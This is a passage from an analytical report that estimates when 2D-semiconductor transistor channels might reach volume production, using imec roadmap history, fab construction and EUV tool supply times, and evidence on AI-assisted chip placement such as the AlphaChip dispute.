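| EUV lithography | 1986, first images at NTT in Japan | 2006, ASML's full-size test machines | 2019, Samsung and TSMC | 33 / 13 years |

The high-k metal gate combines a hafnium-based insulator with high permittivity ("high-k") and a metal gate in place of the earlier silicon one. It was the quickest of the four changes, partly because the industry had no good alternative. The old silicon dioxide insulator was only about 1.2 nm thick, and electrons were tunnelling through it. It also helped that machines that could deposit the new insulator already existed.

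EUV lithography needed a new light source, new mirrors, new masks and new light-sensitive coatings, and for years the light sources were too weak to print wafers at a useful rate. Before the 10-nm node arrived, An Steegen of imec said the industry would ideally have EUV for it. Chipmakers introduced EUV one node later, at 7 nm, according to *Imec sees five semiconductor trends for the 20s decade* (2020).

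The end date can also be unclear. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* describes Samsung's first gate-all-around process as a low-volume trial run. If TSMC's N2 in late 2025 counts as the first volume production instead, the gaps for gate-all-around grow from 34 and 5 years to 37 and 8.

### Which demonstration starts the clock?

The average gap between demonstration and manufacturing is about 24 years if counted from the early demonstrations and 8 years if counted from the later ones. Samavedam's rule of thumb of 20 years is close to the longer average.

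For 2D semiconductors, 2011 is a reasonable early starting date. That year, a group at EPFL in Lausanne, Switzerland, reported a transistor made from a single layer of MoS2 that carried 100 million times more current when on than when off. Adding 24 years gives 2035. Starting instead from the June 2026 demonstration by imec, ASML and TSMC on a 300-mm wafer and adding 8 years gives 2034.

These two dates agree mostly by luck, and both are probably too early. Intel's 2003 transistors already had the new insulator, the new gate and high currents. The 2D transistors of June 2026 still had long channels and an insulator about twice as thick as a competitive device needs. They were at an earlier stage than the later demonstrations in the table, so the eight-year period has probably not started.

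The eight-year average is also shorter because its starting points were picked in hindsight. Many groups demonstrated fin-shaped and gate-all-around transistors over the decades, and it is easy to tell which demonstrations led to a product once the product exists. An engineer in 2002 could not have known whether Intel's device was nine years from production or twenty.

### Candidates that are still waiting

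A list of successes leaves out every technology that never reached production. Carver Mead made a gallium arsenide field-effect transistor at the California Institute of Technology in 1966, and 60 years later III–V compounds have not displaced silicon in mainstream logic. Groups at Delft University of Technology and IBM made the first carbon nanotube transistors in 1998, and after 28 years nanotubes have not displaced it either.

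Leaving out the candidates that have not reached production roughly halves the estimated wait. If every candidate has the same fixed chance of reaching production each year, the best estimate of the average wait is the total number of years all candidates have waited, divided by the number that succeeded. The four successes waited 97 years in total, an average of about 24 years. III–V compounds, nanotubes and 2D semiconductors have together waited another 103 years without success, which raises the total to 200 years and the average to 50.

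New channel materials alone have had no successes in 103 years. If the yearly chance of success were as high as 3%, the probability of seeing none in that time would be only about 4%. Even at that rate, a given material would have only a 37% chance of reaching production by 2041.

This model is crude because it treats the chance of success as constant, when it rises as a technology matures and as silicon gets harder to improve. The list of candidates is also short and somewhat arbitrary, although adding more abandoned ideas would only make the average wait longer.

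III–V compounds are the most useful precedent. In 2013 imec announced FinFETs with III–V channels on 300-mm silicon wafers, a milestone similar to the one 2D transistors reached in 2026. No chipmaker went on to move its advanced logic to III–V channels, and silicon FinFETs and nanosheets continued to improve. So a 300-mm demonstration, though necessary, is weak evidence that production will follow.

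2D semiconductors have some advantages over III–V compounds. They keep their mobility in very thin channels, and manufacturers can add them to a chip at low temperature. Bharadwaj and colleagues list MoS2 and nanotubes as compatible with the 400 °C limit for building on top of finished circuits, and indium arsenide as incompatible. They add that manufacturers can't stack III–V crystals directly on silicon, because the crystals need extra layers in between to fit it.

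### What imec expects from silicon

imec's roadmap is the most detailed public schedule for advanced logic. Its chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, presented the current edition in May 2026. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), a newsletter's guide to that edition, puts the first 2D channels at the A2 node in about 2041. Tom's Hardware gives dates and dimensions for the silicon nodes before it.

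| Node | Year | Gate pitch | Cell height | Footprint compared with N2 | Transistor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N2 | Now | 48 nm | 132 nm | 100% | Nanosheet |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 82% | Nanosheet |
| A10 | 2030–2031 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 65% | Nanosheet |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 53% | Nanosheet or CFET |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 42% | CFET |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 31% | CFET |

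The footprint is the gate pitch multiplied by the cell height, which is the height of a standard logic block. From A10 to A5 the gate pitch stays at 42 nm, so the whole 35% reduction in footprint comes from shorter cells. Stacking the n-type and p-type transistors helps shorten them.

The stalled gate pitch weakens the case for 2D channels in the 2030s, because the shorter gates they allow save little space on their own. Meanwhile, silicon logic can still shrink to less than a third of its present area.

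These dates are plans, and some depend on unfinished technology. In September 2026, imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* described three options for A7: CFETs, nanosheets pushed to their limits, or chips divided into separately optimised layers. imec expects CFETs "most likely from A7 onwards", but they are still immature. On imec's latest test wafers, 85% of the p-type transistors in the lower layer survived the process, up from 45% in earlier results.

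Machines may also arrive late. In February 2023, imec expected high-NA EUV, a version of EUV lithography that prints finer patterns, to enter volume production in 2025 or 2026. Intel's first commercial machine passed its acceptance tests only in December 2025, according to Always Be Curious. imec now expects chipmakers to adopt high-NA at A14, in about 2028, although Tom's Hardware notes that TSMC doesn't plan to use it there. The dimensions of A3 may require hyper-NA, a version for even finer patterns that ASML has so far only put on its roadmap. EUV took 13 years to go from full-size test machines to volume production, so hyper-NA could easily delay A3 and the 2D node after it.

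### How the 2D date moved from 2036 to the 2040s

Every edition of the roadmap since 2022 has put the first 2D channels at A2, but the date of A2 has moved. The 2022 edition put A2 in 2036, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036*. The 2025 edition put the arrival of 2D materials in 2037, according to PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap predicts true 10 nm silicon won't arrive*. (PC Gamer confuses the distance between wires with the distance between gates, but this doesn't affect its dates.) Xataka's *Los chips de 0,3 nm tienen fecha definitiva* confirms that the latest revision delayed A3 from 2035 to 2038.

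Another version of the 2026 roadmap has even later dates. Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034*, citing the Chinese news site 36kr, puts 2D channels in 2043 and a further 2D node in 2046.

A2 comes six steps after N2, and the whole difference between the editions comes from the starting year and the length of each step:

A2 date = N2 date + 6 × years per step

| Edition | N2 | Years per step | A7 | A3 | A2 |
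| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 2024 | 2 | 2030 | 2034 | 2036 |
| 2025 | 2025 | 2 | 2031 | 2035 | 2037 |
| May 2026 | 2026 | 2.5 | 2033 | 2038 | 2041 |
| 2026, Mujtaba's version | 2025 | 3 | 2034 | 2040 | 2043 |

(A few of the dates for N2 and A3 in the older editions follow from the two-year steps rather than from published reports.)

From 2022 to 2026, the date for A2 slipped by five years in the May version and seven in Mujtaba's, which is 1.25 to 1.75 years for every year that passed. The wait for 2D channels was 14 years in 2022 and is 15 or 17 years in 2026.

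If this rate continued, 2D channels would never arrive, but most of the delay came in 2026, when imec lengthened the time between nodes. Between the 2022 and 2025 editions, the date moved by only one year. In January 2026, *FinFETを超えるGAA構造の威力! Samsung推進のMBCFETが実現する高性能チップの未来* (大原, 2026) still described a roadmap with a new node roughly every two years.

The two versions, which give 2041 and 2043, differ mainly in how long they allow for each step. Mujtaba suggests the gap may arise because the years in his version mark the end of development, not the start of production. But that would widen the gap, because production would then start even later than 2043. His dates for the nearest nodes also match production. He puts N2 at 2025, when TSMC began volume production, and A14 at 2028, when TSMC plans to do so.

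Three years between generations fits the recent record better. Tom's Hardware observes that chipmakers now introduce a new generation about every three years, with smaller improvements in between. TSMC also plans to introduce A14 three years after N2. At that pace, A2 would arrive about two years later than the date given in the May edition.

The schedule for wire spacing has slipped further than the one for node names, and spacing is a better measure of progress because chipmakers can give any process whatever name they like. eeNews Europe's *IMEC semiconductor roadmap shows end of metal-pitch scaling* describes an earlier edition of the roadmap, in which the distance from one wire to the next would reach 12 to 16 nm in 2030. Mujtaba now puts those dimensions at about 2037, and Always Be Curious puts them at the A3 node, which means 2038, so the delay is seven or eight years.

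The CFET's date has hardly changed. The 2022 edition put it at the A5 node in about 2032, and it is now a candidate for A7 in 2033. As the nodes slipped, imec moved the CFET to an earlier one. Imec could also move 2D channels to an earlier node if silicon CFETs disappointed, so their position at A2 is not fixed. A planned device can also lose its place. The 2022 edition put the forksheet, an imec design with an insulating wall between the n-type and p-type transistors, before the CFET, but imec's September 2026 options for A7 do not mention it.

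Other forecasts may not be independent evidence. *Innovation Outlook 速報 第６弾 「原子層エレクトロニクス」領域* (安藤 and 横井, 2026), a briefing from NEDO, Japan's public agency for industrial research, gives about 2037 for the market introduction of 2D transistors. It presents this as a generally accepted date, and the date matches imec's 2025 edition, so the later revision probably makes it out of date too.

### Earlier forecasts of silicon's limit

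Engineers have predicted the end of silicon's progress many times. The 2015 ITRS, the industry's former joint roadmap, predicted that shrinking transistors further would stop making economic sense by 2021 (Physics Today, *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years*, 2016). It predicted that manufacturers would keep increasing density by stacking transistors instead.

That forecast was partly right. The gate pitch has nearly stopped shrinking, and the industry is preparing to stack transistors in CFETs, but those transistors will still have silicon channels. Similarly, JST's *研究開発の俯瞰報告書 ナノテクノロジー・材料分野（2023年）* (2023), a survey by Japan's science funding agency, reported that silicon transistors were expected to stop shrinking at a gate length of about 16 nm. It listed a silicon nanosheet or nanowire as the next device.

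大原 reported in January 2026 that the 2024 edition of the IRDS, the IEEE's successor to the ITRS, was still unfinished and that few people consulted it. The IRDS and imec roadmaps both project that the gate pitch will shrink little. The IRDS figures that Ho and colleagues used for their efficiency estimate put it at 38 nm in 2037, and imec's roadmap puts it at 39 nm in 2038.

A forecast that ordinary silicon scaling will reach its limit in the late 2020s can also be compatible with imec's schedule, depending on what "limit" means. Imec expects the gate pitch to stop shrinking at A10, in 2030 or 2031, but expects silicon to keep improving for at least seven years after that.

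### What the chipmakers have announced

Chipmakers publish plans for only a few years ahead. TSMC plans volume production of A14 in 2028 and of two variants, A13 and A12, in 2029, according to UDN's *0.3奈米技術 2038年實現…台積龍頭地位難撼動*. Compared with N2, A14 should be up to 15% faster at the same power or use up to 30% less power at the same speed. A13 should take up 6% less area than A14. TSMC calls the CFET a possible successor to nanosheets and has shown CFET test circuits with about 1,000 transistors.

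Intel's 14A is due at roughly the same time as TSMC's A14, according to Tom's Hardware. Intel had planned to introduce nanosheet transistors with its 20A process in 2024, but it cancelled 20A and introduced them with 18A in 2025. *Imecs Chip-Roadmap bis 2041*, a German blog post, reports that Samsung has moved its 1.4-nm process to 2029. The post is not a strong source, because it gives graphene as an example of a channel material for A2, and graphene makes a poor switch because it has no band gap.

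None of these plans includes a non-silicon channel. This is consistent with 2D channels being 15 years away, since the plans stop at the end of the decade. But it also means the 2041 date comes from a research centre rather than a company that has committed money to a factory.

### When it could happen and when it would pay

The roadmap date for 2D channels seems to reflect both how long engineers need to make the technology work and when chipmakers will first want it.

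The economic explanation has good support. imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* places 2D channels at the A2 node because imec expects channels there to be shorter than 10 nm and thinks silicon will perform poorly at that length. Before A2, silicon can still improve through shorter cells and stacking. imec also gives expected cost as a reason for trying 2D transistors in simpler jobs first.

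The history of the date also suggests that laboratory progress does not determine it. Between 2022 and 2026, researchers made much better p-type contacts, built a processor with nearly 6,000 MoS2 transistors and put both transistor types on a 300-mm wafer. The date still moved later, because the silicon nodes scheduled before it were delayed.

The technology isn't ready either. In January 2025, imec named three obstacles as the most critical: contacts that a factory can make, controllable doping, and combining n-type and p-type transistors. The June 2026 demonstration made progress on the third, but the other two remain, along with problems of yield and reliability.

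If silicon stopped improving in 2030, chipmakers would have a strong reason to speed up, as they did when silicon dioxide became too thin. The later demonstrations in the table of past changes suggest that volume production could then follow in 4 to 13 years, with an average of 8. If engineers could show both types of 2D transistor on a 300-mm wafer by 2030, with short gates, thin insulators and good contacts, volume production would start between 2034 and 2043, or in 2038 if the gap were average.

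That would be only a few years earlier than the roadmap date. The upper part of the range is also more plausible, because a new channel affects more of the process than a new insulator does. So stronger demand alone might bring the change forward from the early 2040s to the late 2030s, but probably not to the early 2030s.

### A baseline without AI acceleration

TSMC plans to start volume production of A14 in late 2028, which is a fairly firm starting point. A2 comes five steps later, so its date depends mainly on how long each step takes.

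| Years per step after A14 | Volume production at A2 |
| --- | --- |
| 2.5 | Mid-2041 |
| 3 | Late 2043 |
| 3.5 | Mid-2046 |

At the current three-year pace, about 2044 is a sensible central estimate for the first advanced processor with 2D channels in its main logic. A delay is more likely than an early arrival, because imec's dates have moved later since 2022 and the steps ahead include the first CFETs, possibly hyper-NA lithography, and then the new channel.

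Some 2D transistors could reach products much earlier. imec plans to use them first as power switches at the A7 node, which would put them in chips in about 2033 or 2034, though silicon transistors would still do the computing.

The new channel would take longer to spread to all new advanced chips. Intel began using high-k metal gates in 2007, and TSMC followed in 2011. TSMC adopted FinFETs about four years after Intel, and gate-all-around transistors more than three years after Samsung. With a similar lag, every leading chipmaker would have 2D channels in its newest process by about 2048. Older processes would continue alongside them. In *What Comes Next*, Heyns compares the arrival of a successor to CMOS with the long period in which vacuum tubes and transistors coexisted, each with its own uses.

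All these dates assume that chipmakers adopt 2D channels at A2. If silicon CFETs are good enough there, chipmakers could postpone the change again or drop it, as they did with III–V channels.

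## How long does it take to build and equip a chip factory?

A new leading-edge fab takes about three years in Taiwan and four to five in the United States, from the decision to build it to mass production. Refitting an existing fab takes about two years, or probably closer to three now if the chipmaker hasn't already ordered its machines. A transistor that could be made mostly with existing tools could therefore spread through existing fabs fairly quickly. If it needed a new kind of lithography, chipmakers could wait more than ten years for the machines alone.

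### From permits to full output

A chipmaker first needs a suitable site and permission to build on it. According to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a modern fab needs ground that hardly vibrates, about 19 million litres of water a day and as much electricity as 50,000 homes. Fabs also produce thousands of tons of hazardous waste a year. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* cites a finding by US presidential advisers that permits for larger projects can take 12 to 18 months.

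Contractors then put up the shell, the building that will hold the clean room and its supporting equipment. A large fab takes 83,000 tons of steel, 600,000 cubic metres of concrete and 30 to 40 million hours of labour, according to figures in Semiconductor Digest from Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at Exyte, which has worked on nearly 300 fabs. If each worker does 170 hours a month, 35 million hours of labour requires an average of about 8,600 workers over two years, or nearly 16,000 over 13 months.

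The clean room covers about 40,000 square metres and holds around 2,000 tools. Each tool needs about 50 connections for power, gases, water, chemicals and exhaust, or about 100,000 in total. After connecting a tool, engineers calibrate it and check that it gives the same results as the others.

TSMC's schedule for its second fab in Arizona allows 9 to 11 months from the first tools to volume production. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) gave October 2026 as the planned start of tool installation. The building is complete, engineers are installing the tools, and volume production should start in the third quarter of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*, a report on TSMC's October 2026 investor conference.

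That leaves time for only two or three full wafer runs, one after another, since each can take more than three months. TSMC can manage with so few because the Arizona fab will copy a process that has been running in Taiwan since 2022, whereas the first fab for a new channel material would have no working process to copy.

A chip factory reaches full output some time after it starts volume production. The chipmaker usually opens part of the clean room first, then adds tools while engineers raise the yield. TSMC's N3 process entered volume production at the end of 2022 and brought in 6% of the company's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2023, 15% in the fourth, and 26% in the fourth quarter of 2024. These shares depend on customer demand as well as factory capacity, but N3 was clearly still growing two years after volume production began.

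### Why the country matters

Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports Exyte's estimates of how long a fab takes to build in each region, including time for permits and design. VerWey instead measured the time from the start of construction to production for 635 new fabs built between 1990 and 2020. Neither includes the time it takes to increase production to full output.

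| Region | VerWey: construction to production | Exyte: permits and design before construction | Exyte: construction | Exyte: total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 19 months | – | – | – |
| South Korea | 20 months | – | – | – |
| Taiwan | 21 months | 6 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| Europe (VerWey includes the Middle East) | 23 months | 10 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| China | 23 months | – | – | – |
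| United States (VerWey: the Americas) | 24 months | 14 months | 24 months | 38 months |
| Southeast Asia | 26 months | 7 months | 16 months | 23 months |

Southeast Asia is the slowest region in VerWey's data but the second fastest in Exyte's. VerWey averages three decades of fabs of all kinds, while Exyte describes current practice in Singapore and Malaysia. Exyte's figure for Taiwan may be optimistic. Blaschitz's example was a single very large fab, and VerWey's average for Taiwan in the 2010s was 21 months for construction alone.

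Exyte's totals, plus about a year for output to grow, come to a little over two and a half years in Taiwan and just over four in the United States. US construction also slowed from an average of 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, according to VerWey, while Chinese construction sped up to 675 days. Fab size explains little of the difference, because China's largest fabs took only 655 days on average.

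Blaschitz attributes Taiwan's speed largely to experience. Taiwanese builders work from drawings with half the detail that Western builders need, because they put up fabs all the time. They also work around the clock, and permits come faster.

Individual projects vary much more than the regional averages:

| Fab | Construction began | Volume production | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung Pyeongtaek, first fab (memory) | May 2015 | July 2017 | 2.2 years |
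| TSMC Fab 18, Taiwan | January 2018 | Spring 2020 | 2.3 years |
| TSMC Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | April 2022 | December 2024 | 2.7 years |
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | April 2021 | Late 2024 | 3.6 years |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | Late 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | 4.7 years |
| Intel Ohio, first fab | September 2022 | 2030 or 2031 (as planned in February 2025) | About 8 years |

TSMC began building its fab in Kumamoto, Japan, a year later than its fab in Arizona, but the two reached production at about the same time, although the Japanese fab makes older and simpler chips. TSMC blamed the slower progress in Arizona on a shortage of specialists who could install the equipment.

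Hartware reports that TSMC has since cut the time to build a fab abroad from about six quarters to four or five. Those figures can only cover part of the work, because the second Arizona fab will have taken nearly five years. Hartware also describes this fab as a year ahead of schedule, but that is relative to a revised date of 2028, and TSMC's original target was 2026.

The slowest projects are poor evidence of how fast a fab can be built. Intel slowed its Ohio project to match its finances and customer demand. Samsung planned to open its fab in Taylor, Texas, in 2024. TrendForce reported a delay to 2025 and linked it to subsidies that had not arrived, and Samsung later moved the date to 2026 while it looked for customers. Micron announced a memory fab in New York in October 2022 but did not break ground until January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries 'mired in NIMBY fights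 and two-year permits'* lists the Micron fab among the projects held up by environmental reviews and local opposition.

A labour shortage could also slow the next round of US fabs. The Straits Times' *Growing shortage of high-skilled workers threatens US chip manufacturing revival* (2026) reports a projected shortage of up to 157,000 skilled workers in the US chip industry by 2030. Robots might eventually fill some of those jobs, but they would have to be built first.

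### Epoch AI's lead times

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long a company has to wait for more AI computing power, depending on how much it wants. Epoch AI used the estimates to forecast slower growth in AI computing.

| What limits the supply | Investment in computing at which this happens | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renting AI chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying AI chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
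| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The $300 billion in the middle column is the level of spending on AI computing at which existing fabs might no longer be enough. The column doesn't show the price of each item; a leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion.

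For the upgrade, Epoch AI allowed 12 to 18 months for ASML to deliver its machines, then several more months to install them and improve yields. For the new fab, it used construction times of about three years in Arizona and an average of two and a half years for US fabs in the 2010s, then added time for permits and preparation. The estimate of 4 to 5 years is based on US fabs, and a fab in Taiwan should take less. Epoch AI also notes that the finishing point is vague, somewhere between the first chips and full capacity.

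The estimate for new fabs still looks reasonable, but the one for upgrades now looks short. According to *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), ASML is taking orders for delivery in 2028, and some customers want to reserve machines for 2029 and 2030. ASML expects demand to exceed its planned output in 2027 and 2028. A chipmaker that orders its first machines in late 2026 may therefore wait about two years, compared with Epoch AI's 12 to 18 months, though companies already in the queue will wait less.

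ASML's order book had already grown by the end of 2025. Its *Strategic report* puts the total at €38.8 billion, about 19 months of machine sales at that year's rate.

### What it takes to make an EUV machine

ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, up from 44 in 2024, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. Of the 48, four were high-NA machines. Tom's Hardware reports a plan for about 65 standard machines in 2026. ASML intends to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, which would mean about 85 and then 110 machines a year. It sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026, which fits the plan for 65 a year. (The figure of 65 a quarter, which sometimes appears online, is about four times too high.)

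By a rough calculation, a year's output of 65 EUV machines could equip seven fabs that each start 50,000 wafers a month. The current model can expose 230 wafers an hour, or about 166,000 in a 30-day month if it never stops. If it manages two-thirds of that, and each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, one machine can handle about 5,500 wafers a month, so each fab needs about nine machines. Memory makers also buy EUV machines, which leaves fewer for processors.

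ASML can't easily make many more EUV machines, because its 5,100 suppliers do most of the work. All the optics come from one of them, Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany, according to the blog longform.social. EUV light can't pass through a glass lens, so the machine steers it with mirrors. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light. After about eleven reflections, including one from the mask that carries the chip's pattern, only about 2% is left (0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02). The mirrors have to be smooth to within a fraction of an atom's width, and polishing and measuring them takes months.

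Because the mirrors lose so much light, the source has to be very bright. A powerful laser, made by the German company Trumpf, hits about 50,000 tiny drops of molten tin every second and turns them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. ASML makes the rest of the source, mostly at its Cymer subsidiary in San Diego.

ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, then takes it apart for shipping. According to VerWey, one machine fills 40 freight containers and travels on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Engineers then reassemble and calibrate it in the fab. Intel received the first parts of its first high-NA machine in December 2023 and finished assembling it in April 2024, but still had to calibrate it.

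Producing more machines therefore means expanding the supply of mirrors, lasers and trained installers together. Such an expansion is possible, since the plan for 2028 is two and a half times the number of standard machines sold in 2025. ASML's machines are also getting faster. Its previous model exposed 160 wafers an hour, and the next one, due in early 2027, should expose 260.

### Refit an old fab or build a new one?

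Chipmakers regularly reuse fabs. 聯合新聞網 reports that TSMC is converting tools from its 5-nm process to make 3-nm chips in Taiwan, in addition to its new construction. ASML also sells upgrades that speed up machines already in a fab. The upgrades take up no extra clean-room space and arrive sooner than a new machine.

But a line makes fewer chips while engineers convert it, and a more complex process can permanently reduce its output. SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association, expects spending on 300-mm memory equipment to rise by 29% in 2026 and another 11% in 2027. Yet it expects memory capacity to grow only from 4.1 to 4.2 million wafers a month between those years, partly because manufacturers are moving to more complex processes.

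According to SEMI's October 2026 count of 300-mm fabs and production lines, reported by the metals news service SMM, construction starts on 20 in 2026 and 18 in 2027, while 13 open in 2026 and 23 in 2027. Construction spending should rise from $47.5 billion in 2026 to $68.4 billion in 2028. *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035* (Han, 2026) reports nearly 89 fabs planned or under construction for 2026 to 2030.

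A company can open fabs more often than each one's construction time suggests if it starts new ones before earlier ones are finished. TSMC plans ten fabs at its Arizona site, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). By December 2026, the first was producing chips, the second was receiving tools, and work had begun on the fifth phase. Although each fab takes years, the site could open a new one every year or so.

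The boldest plan is Terafab, a joint project of Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX in Texas. Musk presented it in March 2026, and Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026) reports a target of volume production in 2028, on a schedule Musk called "very aggressive". Meeting that target, even at the end of 2028, would take less than three years from the announcement. That is close to the time it takes in Taiwan, while TSMC has needed four or five years in the United States.

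Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* gives a planned floor area of 9 million square metres, over 200 times the clean-room area of a typical large fab, but an initial investment of only $16.8 billion. That amount wouldn't pay for one complete leading-edge fab. Large-scale production by 2028 is implausible, but a pilot line or a small first phase by then is plausible, especially with help from TSMC, which has discussed taking over part of the site.

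### Which candidates need new tools?

Once the manufacturing process for a new transistor works, the time it takes to reach production depends largely on how many of a fab's 2,000 tools the chipmaker can keep. No chipmaker has published a full tool list for any of the candidates, so the groups below are approximate.

| Equipment needed | Candidates | Likely wait for equipment |
| --- | --- | --- |
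| Existing tools | Germanium channels; silicon with a ferroelectric gate insulator; reversible logic on silicon | Little, apart from extra copies of some tools |
| Some new tools in existing fabs | 2D semiconductors, carbon nanotubes, III–V compounds, bismuth oxyselenide, tunnel and impact-ionization transistors, spin logic; also the silicon CFET | Two to three years once toolmakers have production models |
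| A new equipment industry | Superconducting logic at the scale of AI data centres; any device that needs a new kind of lithography | Ten years or more |

Germanium is in the first group because fabs already deposit silicon–germanium crystals in ordinary transistors. The silicon CFET almost belongs in that group too. Its more difficult version needs wafer bonding and deeper etching, but fabs already use similar bonding machines to make other chips.

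Carbon nanotubes could move between groups. The MIT team that built the RV16X-NANO processor deposited nanotubes by soaking wafers in a liquid containing them, using equipment that the two commercial factories already had. But the tubes landed in a tangle, and sorting and aligning them for millions of wafers would take machines that nobody sells yet.

Many ordinary chipmaking tools can make superconducting chips, but a new industry would have to supply dense memory that works at very low temperatures and refrigeration plants far larger than those in today's laboratories.

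New lithography takes the longest. ASML spent almost ten years on high-NA EUV before it delivered a machine that met its full specification, and standard EUV took even longer. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel and Samsung plan to start production with high-NA machines in 2028 and TSMC in 2030 or 2031. If hyper-NA machines are late, they would delay silicon transistors at the A2 node as much as 2D ones.

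### What standard tools do for 2D transistors

2D semiconductors belong in the middle group because imec, ASML and TSMC made transistors from them with standard 300-mm tools and EUV lithography. A chipmaker could therefore keep its buildings, most of its lithography machines and nearly all its metal-wiring equipment. It could convert one production line at a time instead of building a second industry alongside silicon.

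A new 2D fab that uses EUV would also compete with silicon fabs for ASML's machines. Converting an old fab avoids most of that competition if the 2D process needs no more EUV exposures than the silicon process it replaces.

The supply of 2D crystal could be a bigger obstacle. Suppose each wafer needs three stacked sheets of MoS2 and three of WSe2, grown elsewhere and transferred one by one. A fab starting 50,000 wafers a month would need 300,000 sheets a month. A reactor that takes an hour to grow each sheet can make about 720 a month, so the fab would need over 400 reactors, plus machines to transfer the sheets. These would be a large addition to a fab with 2,000 tools. The fab would need fewer reactors if each one grew many sheets at once, or if the crystal were grown directly on the chip's wafer.

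No toolmaker has had to supply such reactors in those numbers. A toolmaker would first have to turn a laboratory machine into one that runs day and night with consistent results, and it has little reason to pay for that until a chipmaker commits to buying the reactors. At the industry's usual pace there is plenty of time, because a fab takes three to five years to build and equip, and the first 2D node is at least fifteen years away.

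If the research finished much sooner, waiting for equipment would start to delay production. A chipmaker could save two or three years by ordering tools before the process worked, as TSMC does for its ordinary nodes. But with a new channel material, it would risk billions of dollars on machines that might be the wrong ones.

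## What has AI sped up in semiconductor research so far?

AI has sped up several tasks in semiconductor research, most of all simulation. A learned model can reproduce some simulation results hundreds of thousands of times faster than the original software. In a simulated contest, an engineer and an algorithm together halved the cost of tuning one manufacturing step. The evidence is weaker for chip design, where experts dispute the best-known result, and for running factories, where companies keep most of their figures private. Each of these results covers a single task, so none shows how much sooner a new transistor would reach production.

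### Placing the blocks of a chip

Before designers wire up a chip, they decide where to put its large blocks, such as memory arrays. Good positions keep the wires short, which makes the chip faster and saves energy. Google's AlphaChip chooses these positions using reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns through trial and error which choices lead to good scores. It places the blocks one at a time and gets a score only after the last one, based on estimates of wire length and crowding.

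Google described its AlphaChip layout method in *Nature* in 2021 and claimed that it took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of its AI chips. It also describes a blind internal test on 20 blocks, in which AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Google wouldn't risk a valuable product on poor layouts, so its use of them is good evidence that they work. But all these figures come from AlphaChip's developers, and none shows how much time the method saved.

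Academic researchers who tested AlphaChip themselves came to a different conclusion. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) found that it generally did worse in their tests than simulated annealing, a much older technique. Annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. It also accepts some harmful changes, but fewer over time, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre layout.

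Goldie and colleagues replied that the test was unfair because it left out pre-training, in which AlphaChip first trains on other chips. When laying out one processor, a pre-trained version took 6 hours to reach the quality that a version without pre-training reached in 48. They also objected that the test used about a twentieth as many programs to generate training layouts, stopped the training too early and relied on old 45-nm and 12-nm designs.

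Cheng and colleagues then repeated the work with Google's own pre-trained model, about ten times as many practice programs, twice the recommended amount of training and some 7-nm designs. Annealing still produced shorter wiring in seven of nine cases. AlphaChip had better timing in six of the nine by the paper's count, although its table of results shows five. Their figures for one four-core processor, in a 45-nm process, show how much the methods differ in speed:

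| Method | Time | Computing used (CPU-hours) | Total wire length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 64 hours | 21,500 | 33.2 m |
| Simulated annealing | 11 hours | 900 | 28.9 m |
| Cadence's commercial program | 20 minutes | 2.6 | 23.1 m |
| Human experts | Under 12 hours | – | 25.9 m |

Part of the problem may be the score that AlphaChip tries to improve. When Cheng and colleagues compared 30 finished layouts of one chip, the score was only loosely related to the final wire length and hardly at all to timing. AlphaChip also learns slowly because the score arrives late. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing too many attempts and proposes learning the score from experts' layouts instead.

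Neither side is neutral, since Goldie and her co-authors developed AlphaChip and Kahng helped develop a rival program that Google's original paper claimed to beat. The academic results are easier to check because the group published its code and test designs, while Google's best results are on private designs. AlphaChip can clearly produce layouts good enough for advanced chips, but the public tests don't show that it is faster than ordinary software.

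### Language models that design circuits

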